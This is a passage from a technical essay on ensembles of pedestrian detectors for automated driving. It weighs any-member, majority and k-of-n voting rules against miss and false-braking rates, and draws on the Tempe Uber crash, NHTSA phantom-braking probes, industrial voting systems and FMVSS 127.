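where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the pedestrian and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car that detects the pedestrian at 80 metres has to brake at 1.3 m/s², and a detection one second later raises this to 1.6. At 30 metres the same delay raises it from 3.7 to 8.1 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the physical limit. On two large collections of driving recordings, they found that between 65 and 93 percent of perception errors fell below their thresholds for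 a critical error.

Detectors are more likely to miss pedestrians who are partly hidden. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues list the published results of ten detectors on CityPersons, a set of labelled street images. The usual score on CityPersons is the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. BGCNet, one of the better detectors, scored 6.1 percent for pedestrians who were at least 90 percent visible and 43.9 percent for those who were less than 65 percent visible.

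*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Its detector missed 87.3 percent of pedestrians in images selected for occlusion, crowds and small figures, but 95.5 percent in randomly chosen images.

How long a miss lasts also matters, because a car does not base its decisions on single frames. Its *tracker* links detections across frames and keeps predicting an object's position when the detector briefly loses it. *The missing link* (2021) calculates how many misses it takes to cause a crash with a stopped car. The detector in its example processes ten lidar scans per second, and the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case found by physics calculations and simulation, a car driving at 40 km/h stops braking 19.65 metres from the obstacle and accelerates instead, and the crash becomes unavoidable after 0.48 seconds. That is five more missed frames,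 so a crash requires at least 14 misses. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use the same nine and five frames in a safety argument for a camera-based detector.

The longest approach in the example lasts 55 frames. If the detector missed the stopped car in 10 percent of frames, independently in each frame, a dangerous number of misses (14 or more) would occur in about one approach in 1,200. If it instead missed one car in ten throughout the approach and always saw the other nine, the miss rate would still be 10 percent, but a dangerous number of misses would occur in one approach in ten. *The missing link* notes that both kinds of error exist. Rain may disturb each frame separately, while a car with an awkwardly reflecting surface causes the same error in every frame.

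Much shorter gaps in detection can be dangerous at higher speeds. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated attacks that made the vehicle ahead disappear from perception. On a highway, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3 percent of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

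These examples concern vehicles, but a tracker handles pedestrians the same way, so they strengthen the case for the any-member rule. Under this rule, the tracker in *The missing link* drops a pedestrian only after all n members have missed that person in nine consecutive frames. This helps a lot when the members' misses are scattered over different frames, but little when a dark coat or a parked van hides the pedestrian from all of them for the whole approach. $A_1$ measured on separate images can therefore be misleading about safety, because two ensembles with the same $A_1$ may differ greatly in how often all their members miss the same person for a second or more.

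### Scores that single out dangerous misses

An ordinary accuracy score gives a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same weight as one on a distant pavement. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the problem with a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false reports. Its precision (the share of its reports that are correct) is 100 percent, and its recall (the share of real objects that it finds) is 56 percent. But the proposed safety score is zero, because one of the missed objects is a cyclist the car could hit. *EPSM* (2025) likewise combines how imminent a collision is with how severe it would be.

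Feifel and colleagues define danger by braking distance. For a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road, they add up the reaction distance, the braking distance, a safety margin and the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, and get 22 metres. They count clearly visible pedestrians within that distance as *foreground*. Of the 2,549 pedestrians in their test images, 348 are in the foreground, 1,269 are clearly visible but farther away, and the rest are hidden by objects, by other people or by both.

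They also group false alarms by how much each would disturb the car. A box that is the wrong size for a real pedestrian, or slightly to one side, matters less than a *ghost detection*, which matches no pedestrian. They trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs. The table gives each design's mean log-average miss rate on the standard benchmark and on foreground pedestrians, with only ghost detections counted as false alarms in the second case.

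| Network design | Standard benchmark | Foreground, ghost detections only |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The design that ranks second on the standard benchmark ranks last for nearby pedestrians, and the one that ranks last on the benchmark ranks second for nearby pedestrians. Some differences in the last column are within the variation between training runs, but a developer who picks ensemble members by their standard scores could still discard the networks most useful at close range.

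Feifel and colleagues also lowered each detector's confidence threshold until it missed as few foreground pedestrians as possible. Thirty-seven of the 44 detectors then found all 348, and the other seven each missed one, or 0.29 percent. At these thresholds, even the detector with the fewest ghost detections produced 0.48 per image, or about one in every two images. A single network can therefore come close to zero dangerous misses if enough false alarms are acceptable, and an any-member rule has to be compared with that alternative.

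Other researchers define danger by *time-to-collision*, the time until the car and the pedestrian would collide if neither changed speed or direction. In *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) examined how a moderately accurate detector performed in 142 recorded encounters. In 17 of them, it missed the pedestrian or placed the bounding box badly when the time-to-collision was under two seconds. In one encounter, it first detected the pedestrian at 2.5 seconds and lost them at about 2.25.

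However, time-to-collision misses many dangerous encounters. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), 99 percent of the pedestrian situations it flagged as critical were critical, but the reported scores imply that it flagged only about 3 percent of all critical situations. A measure designed for pedestrians and cyclists flagged 45 percent, with a precision of 96 percent.

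Some evidence suggests that safety-weighted scores predict crashes better than ordinary ones. Liao and colleagues compared detectors' scores with their collision rates in a driving simulator. Mean average precision, the most common accuracy score for detectors, had a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value with collision rate. The correlation was 0.93 for a score that also checks whether the predicted box covers the side of the object facing the car and places the object no farther away than it is. When they trained a complete driving model with a loss function that gives more weight to the near side of objects, its collision rate fell by nearly 30 percent.

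### Separate channels

If each detector can trigger braking alone, engineers want detectors with different weaknesses. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) requires a redundant sensor source to check for missed objects and false detections, because a monitor that receives only the original detector's data is unlikely to find objects missing from those data.

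Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, has promoted a design of this kind called True Redundancy. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. The company argues that both should fail at the same moment far less often than either fails alone. This is the argument for a high $A_1$ with n = 2, applied to whole subsystems instead of single networks.

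A car with two complete channels still needs a rule for when only one of them reports a pedestrian, and that rule need not be the any-member rule. In 2024 Mobileye described a scheme called Primary–Guardian–Fallback, in which a guardian checks the primary component's output and the car switches to a fallback if the check fails. Such a scheme selects between channels, so it can reject a correct detection made by only one channel, which the any-member rule would have acted on.

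### Ensembles built around the costliest errors

Developers can also take into account that some errors do more harm than others when they train the members. *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles* (Alpizar Santana, 2022) points out that ordinary training treats all confusions alike, so reading a 30 km/h sign as 130 km/h counts the same as reading it as 20 km/h. The thesis also cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. The car's software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time.

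The method has four steps:

1. Train a set of networks in the ordinary way.
2. Have experts state how often each class occurs, how much harm each confusion would cause and how much risk is acceptable, and use this to find the confusions that exceed the limit.
3. Train further networks with loss functions that penalise those confusions more heavily, so that each network reduces one risk or a few.
4. Search for good combinations of ordinary and risk-aware networks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate ensembles and keeps the best.

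The search returns the set of ensembles for which no other candidate is better on accuracy or risk without being worse on the other. For object detection, Alpizar Santana adds three algorithms for merging the members' bounding boxes and tests them on photographs with 20 classes of object, including people. In a simulated vehicle, switching between ensembles as the car entered different surroundings reduced crashes. A risk-aware member, like network 5 in the table of ten images, may be valuable under an any-member rule despite mediocre overall accuracy, but a majority vote could easily overrule it.

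### Training for one correct member

*Multiple choice learning* goes further and trains an ensemble directly for 1-out-of-n accuracy. Ordinary training reduces every member's loss (a number that measures how wrong its output is) on every example. Multiple choice learning counts only the smallest loss among the members:

$$\sum_{i}\min_{m}\;\ell\big(y_i,f_m(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f_m(x_i)$ is the output of member m on example i, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The loss on an example is therefore almost zero when one member is right, even if the others are badly wrong.

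The original method assigned each example to the member with the lowest loss on it, trained all members fully on their own examples, and repeated the cycle. This is too slow for large networks. In *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2016) combine assignment and training. Their algorithm runs a small batch of examples through all members, finds the member with the lowest loss on each example, and adjusts only that member's weights for it. So a member that starts out slightly better on birds gets more training on birds and improves further. In their experiments, this was five times faster than the original method. They intend it for systems in which a later component, or a human, can pick the right answer from several.

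The same group had measured the effects in *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015). They trained four small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and varied how many of the networks the algorithm updated on each picture, where updating all four is ordinary training.

| Members updated per picture | Average single-network accuracy | Pooled accuracy | 1-out-of-4 accuracy |
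|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 28.4% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 75.2% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 79.8% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 80.7% | 89.8% |

By the identity from the previous section, the four k-out-of-4 accuracies with one update per picture must add up to four times the single-network accuracy of 24.5%, or 98 percentage points. $A_1$ accounts for 93.1 of these, which leaves 4.9 for the other three combined, so two or more members are right on fewer than one picture in twenty. Compared with ordinary training, $A_1$ gains only 3.3 points, while the other three lose a total of 213. Updating three members per picture keeps most of the gain in $A_1$ and lowers pooled accuracy by only one point, though single-network accuracy still falls by almost 17 points.

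The method failed when used to train larger networks from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, because each network received too few examples per batch. It worked on five networks that had already been trained. It raised their 1-out-of-5 accuracy from 70.5 to 74.7 percent, but lowered single-network accuracy from 57.2 to 46.5 percent and pooled accuracy from 60.3 to 55.2 percent.

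More recent work keeps the basic idea but changes the update. *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* (Perera, Letzelter and colleagues, 2024) lets every member learn from each example at first, in proportion to how well it does, and gradually narrows the update to the best one. This makes chance events early in training less likely to leave some members unused. *Multiple Choice Learning of Low Rank Adapters for Language Modeling* (Letzelter, Malard and colleagues, 2025) trains several small add-on modules for one language model in this way, so that the model can produce different captions for the same image or recording.

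### Careless members

Critics can object that 1-out-of-n accuracy rewards guessing. Suppose five programs each toss a coin to decide whether a scene contains a pedestrian. At least one is right in 31 of 32 cases, so their 1-out-of-5 accuracy is 96.9 percent, higher than many real ensembles achieve.

Multiple choice learning can produce members of this sort. In *Confident Multiple Choice Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2017) used it to train five small networks on CIFAR-10 and reported each member's accuracy by class. One member recognised 99.9 percent of the birds and 0.0 percent of every other class, as would a program that answered "bird" to nearly every picture. With ten members for the ten classes, at least one member was right on every test picture, but the pooled answer was wrong on 76.9 percent of the pictures.

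A test in *Why M Heads are Better than One* supports the same conclusion. The researchers divided the ten classes among four networks at random and trained each network only on its own two or three classes. This gave each network a much easier task but no way of recognising the other classes. Even so, the average 1-out-of-4 accuracy over 100 such divisions was 91.8 percent, two percentage points above the ordinary ensemble's.

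The objection rules out $A_1$ as the only measure of an ensemble, but not the any-member rule. That rule needs a high $A^{+}_{1}$ in scenes with a pedestrian and a high $A^{-}_{n}$ in empty ones. The coin-tossing programs score 96.9 percent on the first and 3.1 percent on the second, so a car that used them would brake almost everywhere. Supporters of the rule can therefore require each member to have a low false-alarm rate before the car acts on that member's report alone.

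Lee, Hwang and colleagues also show that specialised members need not be overconfident outside their specialty. For each training example, their method trains the best member on the correct label, as before, and trains the others to give all classes the same probability. Members not trained on similar examples then contribute little to the pooled answer, instead of being confidently wrong. The table compares five small networks under the three kinds of training.

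| Training | All five members wrong | Pooled answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.65% | 15.34% |
| Multiple choice learning | 4.40% | 60.40% |
| Confident multiple choice learning | 3.32% | 14.78% |

The last row includes two further changes, one that lets members share some internal features and one that simplifies the training of the non-specialists. With five larger ResNet-20 networks, the share of pictures on which all members failed fell from 3.83 percent under independent training to 2.79 percent, and the pooled error fell from 10.18 to 8.75 percent. An ensemble can therefore have both fewer shared failures and a better combined answer, at least on pictures that always contain one of ten known objects. Pedestrian detection is harder because most places in the image contain nobody, and every member has to recognise that.

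## The case for requiring several networks to agree

Most stretches of road have nobody on them, so a detector has far more opportunities to give a false alarm than to miss a pedestrian. Under the any-member rule, the car acts on every false alarm from every network, so adding a network can never remove a false alarm, however strongly the networks' errors are correlated. If each network gives false alarms in 5 percent of empty scenes, independently of the others, the any-member rule produces them in 9.8 percent of empty scenes with two networks, 14.3 percent with three and 40 percent with ten.

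People soon stop trusting a system that mostly raises false alarms. In the earlier example of five detectors, with a pedestrian in one scene out of a hundred, only about 4 percent of reports under the any-member rule concern a real person, compared with 90 percent under the majority vote.

### Comparing the rules at the same false-alarm rate

Developers can reduce false alarms under the any-member rule by raising each network's confidence threshold, but each network then misses more people. Suppose a system of five independent networks may give false alarms in at most 1 percent of empty scenes. Under the any-member rule, each network may give false alarms in only 0.2 percent of those scenes. Under a majority vote, each may do so in up to 10.6 percent, so the networks can use much lower thresholds.

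The benefit depends on how quickly misses increase as the threshold rises. The table assumes that a network's confidence scores are normally distributed both in empty scenes and in scenes with a pedestrian, with the same spread but a higher mean when a pedestrian is present. The distance between the means is set so that a network with 5 percent false alarms has 10 percent misses, as in the earlier example. Every row has a combined false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

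| Rule | False alarms per network | Misses per network | Misses under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2% | 48% | 2.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 3.3% | 14% | 0.17% |
| 3 of 5 | 10.6% | 4.7% | 0.10% |
| 4 of 5 | 22% | 1.5% | 0.23% |
| 5 of 5 | 40% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the any-member rule misses about 27 times as many pedestrians as the majority vote. This is probably the best theoretical argument for requiring agreement, because it applies even when misses are the main concern. But real scores are less regular, and correlation between the networks narrows the differences between the rules. If all five networks always gave the same score, every rule would miss 27 percent.

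### Cars that brake for nothing

A car that brakes hard on an empty road can be hit from behind. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration stepped up an investigation into the emergency braking of Honda CR-Vs and Accords. It had received 1,294 complaints of unwarranted braking. Across all its sources, including Honda's records, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the problem. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or described it as normal.

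About 3 million vehicles are under investigation, according to CBT News. Even if unwarranted braking caused all 47 crashes, that would be one reported crash per 64,000 vehicles over several years. A second investigation, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports and three alleged crashes. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025), a page on a site that collects car complaints, lists that investigation as pending and shows no recall.

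The best-known case was milder. From late 2021, many Tesla owners complained of "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slowed down with nothing ahead of it. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). The investigation covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, but NHTSA identified no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Complaints to NHTSA fell to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

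Tesla's unwarranted braking came from cruise control and the driver-assistance features Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA treats as distinct from emergency braking. But Honda's came from the emergency braking system itself, which intervenes when a crash seems imminent. NHTSA noticed that some of the Tesla data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. That fits the idea that a second type of sensor had been filtering out false alarms, but the timing is weak evidence.

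Automatic emergency braking is now in so many cars that rare errors add up. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have met a commitment to fit the system to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the US. If 3 million cars each drove for 300 hours a year and braked needlessly once every 100,000 hours on average, they would brake needlessly 9,000 times a year.

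### The Tempe crash

Concern about false alarms can also lead developers to make a car slower to brake for real people. In the fatal Uber crash from the previous section, a Volvo SUV driven by experimental software hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded.

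| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
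| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

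Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second pause out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause, which Uber called *action suppression*, began when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a crash after the pause, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

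Judging by the recorded speeds, the pause probably did less harm than the limits on hard braking and the earlier failure to predict her path. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 70 km/h and had about 22 metres left. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to just under 30 km/h. But because the software limited how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away. By the braking formula in the previous section, a deceleration of about 3 m/s² would have been enough to stop in time.

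The human operator was the main safeguard against such failures. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Supporters of agreement can cite the Tempe crash to show that developers who do not trust a system's alarms restrict its response, even to correct alarms. But the crash also supports independent channels that can brake alone. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed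 to below 16 km/h in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving, and let that software brake up to its limits even when braking could not prevent a collision.

The same report lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB gives no causes, so these crashes may have had nothing to do with unwarranted braking.

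### Voting in industrial safety systems

Engineers at chemical plants and power stations have dealt with the same trade-off for decades. A safety system shuts down, or *trips*, the process when a measurement such as pressure passes a limit. A *missed trip* leaves a dangerous process running, and a *false trip* stops a safe one. To reduce these errors, engineers install n measuring channels and trip the process when at least k of them show a measurement past the limit. They write these k-of-n rules as 1oo2 ("one out of two"), 2oo2 or 2oo3, with k first and n second.

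Let p be the probability that a channel misses a real danger and q the probability that it signals a danger when there is none. The table assumes independent channels, and its percentages use the earlier values, p = 10 percent and q = 5 percent.

| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips | Tolerates one missed signal? | Tolerates one false signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | p = 10% | q = 5% | No | No |
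| 1oo2 | p² = 1% | 2q − q² = 9.8% | Yes | No |
| 2oo2 | 2p − p² = 19% | q² = 0.25% | No | Yes |
| 2oo3 | 3p² − 2p³ = 2.8% | 3q² − 2q³ = 0.7% | Yes | Yes |

The 2oo3 arrangement is the usual compromise because a system needs at least three channels to tolerate one error of either kind. It has almost three times as many missed trips as 1oo2 and almost three times as many false trips as 2oo2, but fewer of both than a single channel. It also makes maintenance easier, because technicians can disconnect one channel for testing while the other two continue to protect the plant as a 1oo2 or 2oo2 system.

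A plant that shuts down unnecessarily loses production, and restarting it carries some risk, but a stopped process is usually in a safe state. A car that has just stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe, so the standard argument for 1oo2, that an unnecessary stop is better than a missed one, is weaker on the road than in a factory. Comparing neural networks to plant sensors also makes the networks look more reliable than they are. A pressure sensor in good repair rarely fails, and when it does, the fault is often in that sensor alone. Neural networks make errors in normal operation, and a dark or crowded image may cause errors in all of them.

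### Mobileye's majority of three

Mobileye, whose two-channel design appears in the previous section, argued for 2oo3 in its 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The paper, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, is best known for its formal rules on safe distances and right of way, but it also discusses how to make dangerous sensing errors rare enough. The argument covers both misses and ghost detections.

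Suppose three sensing subsystems, based for example on cameras, radar and lidar, each miss a dangerous object with probability at most p. Their errors need not be completely independent. It is enough that the probability of any two failing together is at most c times what independence would give, for some moderate number c. A majority vote misses the object only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so

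$$P(\text{majority misses})\le 3\,c\,p^2$$

The same bound holds for ghosts. With p at one in 100,000 and c = 1, the bound is three in ten billion. The any-member rule would have an even lower bound for misses, but it could produce three times as many ghosts as a single subsystem. Mobileye also expects redundancy to reduce the amount of test data needed, because of the squared term.

The bound then depends on c, which equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p by the earlier formula for two members with error correlation ρ. With p at one in 100,000, raising the correlation from 0.00001 to 0.01 raises c from 2 to about 1,000 and makes the bound 500 times worse. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in most experiments.

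A majority vote also needs a yes/no question. If three subsystems each estimate where a lane runs or which path the car should follow, they may give three different answers, and none will have a majority. Mobileye's later Primary–Guardian–Fallback scheme, described in the previous section, avoids this problem because the guardian only has to judge whether the primary component's answer is acceptable.

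Like a majority vote, this arrangement gives a bad result only if at least two components fail at once. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback takes over. If only the guardian is wrong and rejects a good answer, the fallback supplies another good one. If only the fallback is wrong, the car doesn't use it, because the guardian has accepted the primary's answer. When the answer is yes or no, and the guardian makes its own judgement and accepts the primary's answer if the two match, the fallback only breaks ties, so the scheme is exactly a majority vote.

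### Rules that limit both errors

The US rule on automatic emergency braking for light vehicles, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, sets requirements for both braking and not braking. NHTSA adopted it in 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians by day and night, and brake automatically for an imminent collision with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

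The rule includes two tests for false activation, each based on a well-known source of false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked vehicles at the same speed. In both tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. The tests do not measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic, so an any-member ensemble could pass them and still brake far too often.

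Carmakers have opposed the rule from the start. After NHTSA made minor changes in November 2024 and denied their other requests, the head of their main trade association predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers without really improving safety. The association went to court in January 2025, but by April 2026 the case was on hold, as Harris and colleagues report. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The proposal is not final, so the 2029 deadline still applies. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking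 Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users in further danger.

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, can set numerical limits on each kind of error. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural network in SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs in a simulator. The system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its network may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its false-positive rate within 80 metres may be at most 0.1 percent per image. In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, the network may miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

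Under these limits, three networks are easier to work with than two. Suppose several independent networks each just meet the limits of 7 and 0.1 percent.

| Arrangement | Misses (limit 7%) | False positives per image (limit 0.1%) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 0.5% | 0.2% | No |
| 2oo2 | 13.5% | 0.0001% | No |
| 2oo3 | 1.4% | 0.0003% | Yes |

SMIRK processes ten images a second, so its false-positive limit of 0.1 percent per image still allows one false pedestrian detection every 100 seconds on average. The system therefore brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian, the radar detects an object on a collision course, and a separate check confirms that the camera image resembles the network's training data. This is an AND rule across different kinds of evidence, even though SMIRK uses only one pedestrian detector.

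Testing the false-alarm limit may be harder than testing the limit on misses. Borg and colleagues found that simulated training data are least valid for negative examples, things that are not pedestrians. A developer can simulate many people walking across a road, but cannot easily anticipate all the shadows, signs and statues that a network might classify as pedestrians.

### The lone correct detection

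Opponents reply that requiring agreement discards correct detections in the hardest scenes. In image 5 of the earlier table, for example, a majority vote discards the correct detection that only network 5 made. Although voting improves accuracy on images that most of the networks get right, it lowers accuracy on those that most get wrong.

If five independent networks each had BGCNet's log-average miss rates from the previous section (6.1 percent for clearly visible pedestrians and 43.9 percent for more heavily hidden ones), a majority vote would miss 0.2 percent of the visible pedestrians but 39 percent of the hidden ones. The any-member rule would miss 1.6 percent of the hidden pedestrians. A majority vote does worse than a single network on any group of pedestrians that each network misses more than half the time. If each of the five networks missed 60 percent of a group, for example,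 the vote would miss 68 percent.

This objection limits the earlier comparison at equal false-alarm rates, which treated all pedestrians as equally hard to detect. Lower thresholds also make each network more likely to detect hidden pedestrians, but a majority vote benefits only if that probability rises above one half. An overall miss rate can conceal the problem, because clearly visible pedestrians may make up most of the test set.

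Supporters of requiring agreement can answer that the number of reports required could depend on the response. An emergency stop for a false alarm can endanger people, but slowing gently rarely does. A car could therefore ease off the accelerator or brake lightly when one network reports a pedestrian, and brake hard only when a second agrees. This works best when the lone report comes early. In the Tempe crash, moderate braking would have been enough 3.9 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds, stopping in time required harder braking than the software allowed.

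## The case for one stronger network instead of several

The comparisons so far have ignored the extra computation that an ensemble needs. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one, and a car's computer has only a fraction of a second for each image. Supporters of a single network would use all of that computation for one larger network and judge it by its own accuracy. The larger network may need only a small improvement to match the ensemble, because in the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.5, a majority vote of five networks was hardly better than one network.

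The larger versions of EfficientDet, a family of detectors, may exceed a car's limits on computation or response time, according to *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) combines three networks that predict how road users will move. The researchers call running several models the method's biggest drawback, and they plan to train one network to reproduce the combined output.

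### Comparisons at equal cost

Researchers often measure a network's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps needed to process one input. In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) averaged the outputs of eight narrow networks on CIFAR-10. The ensemble matched the 95 percent accuracy of one much wider network, using 80 million FLOPs instead of 150 million. On ImageNet they used EfficientNets, a family of classifiers numbered by size from B0 to B7. Ensembles of B0 networks gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and computation than a single B1, but two B3 networks were more accurate than one B4 and needed fewer FLOPs.

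*Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern with larger networks. Two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 with 20.5 billion FLOPs instead of 37 billion, but single networks were more accurate when little compute was available. A possible explanation is that small networks err mainly because they are too simple for the task, and averaging cannot remove a weakness that every member shares. The errors of large networks may depend more on chance in training, and averaging reduces such errors.

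Wang and colleagues also tested *cascades*, which run a second network only if the first is not confident enough. One cascade matched B7 with 5.4 times fewer operations on average. The average matters less in a car, whose computer must handle the most demanding image, although developers can choose a cascade with a fixed maximum number of operations. A more serious problem is that if the first network confidently misses a pedestrian, the cascade ends and no other network processes the image.

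In tests with equal computing resources, a single network therefore does better than an ensemble mainly when those resources are limited, which may well be the case in a car. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an ensemble offers anything that an equally accurate larger network does not. It compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) of 0.084, and both scored 0.210 on a newer, harder test set.

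The researchers then measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18 on each image. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81, and 0.76 on the harder set, about what one would expect from two equally good ensembles. Ensembles also did no better on unfamiliar images than single networks that were equally accurate on familiar ones, even when the ensembles' members had different designs.

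Abe and colleagues matched the two systems on performance, so their experiment does not show which takes less compute. It also evaluates the pooled answer, whose Brier score does not measure how often all four networks fail together. A developer considering the any-member rule needs to know that rate.

### The disagreement-error ratio

A developer who already has one good network can estimate whether more of the same kind would help. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define the *disagreement-error ratio* r as the share of inputs on which two randomly drawn members give different answers, divided by the members' average error rate. They relate it to the *ensemble improvement rate* (EIR), the fraction of the average member's errors that voting removes. For yes/no questions, they prove that

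$$r-1\le \mathrm{EIR}\le r$$

The proof assumes that the ensemble is *competent*, meaning roughly that the correct answer wins close votes at least as often as it loses them. This assumption held in the tasks checked.

For n members with the same error rate p and error correlation ρ, the ratio is

$$r=2(1-p)(1-\rho)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where the last factor allows for drawing the same member twice. For five networks with 10 percent errors, r is 1.44 if the errors are independent and 0.72 at a correlation of 0.5. The majority vote removes 91 percent of the errors in the first case and 16 percent in the second, so the bounds hold but are loose. The ratio drops below 1 once the correlation exceeds about 0.31.

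In Theisen and colleagues' experiments, many networks that fitted their training data perfectly had ratios below 1. Ensembles of 25 BERT language models had low ratios on all seven tasks tested, and voting helped them much less than it helped random forests, which combine many decision trees. But the experiments always compared an ensemble with its average member, so a low ratio is a reason not to add similar networks but does not prove that a larger network would do better.

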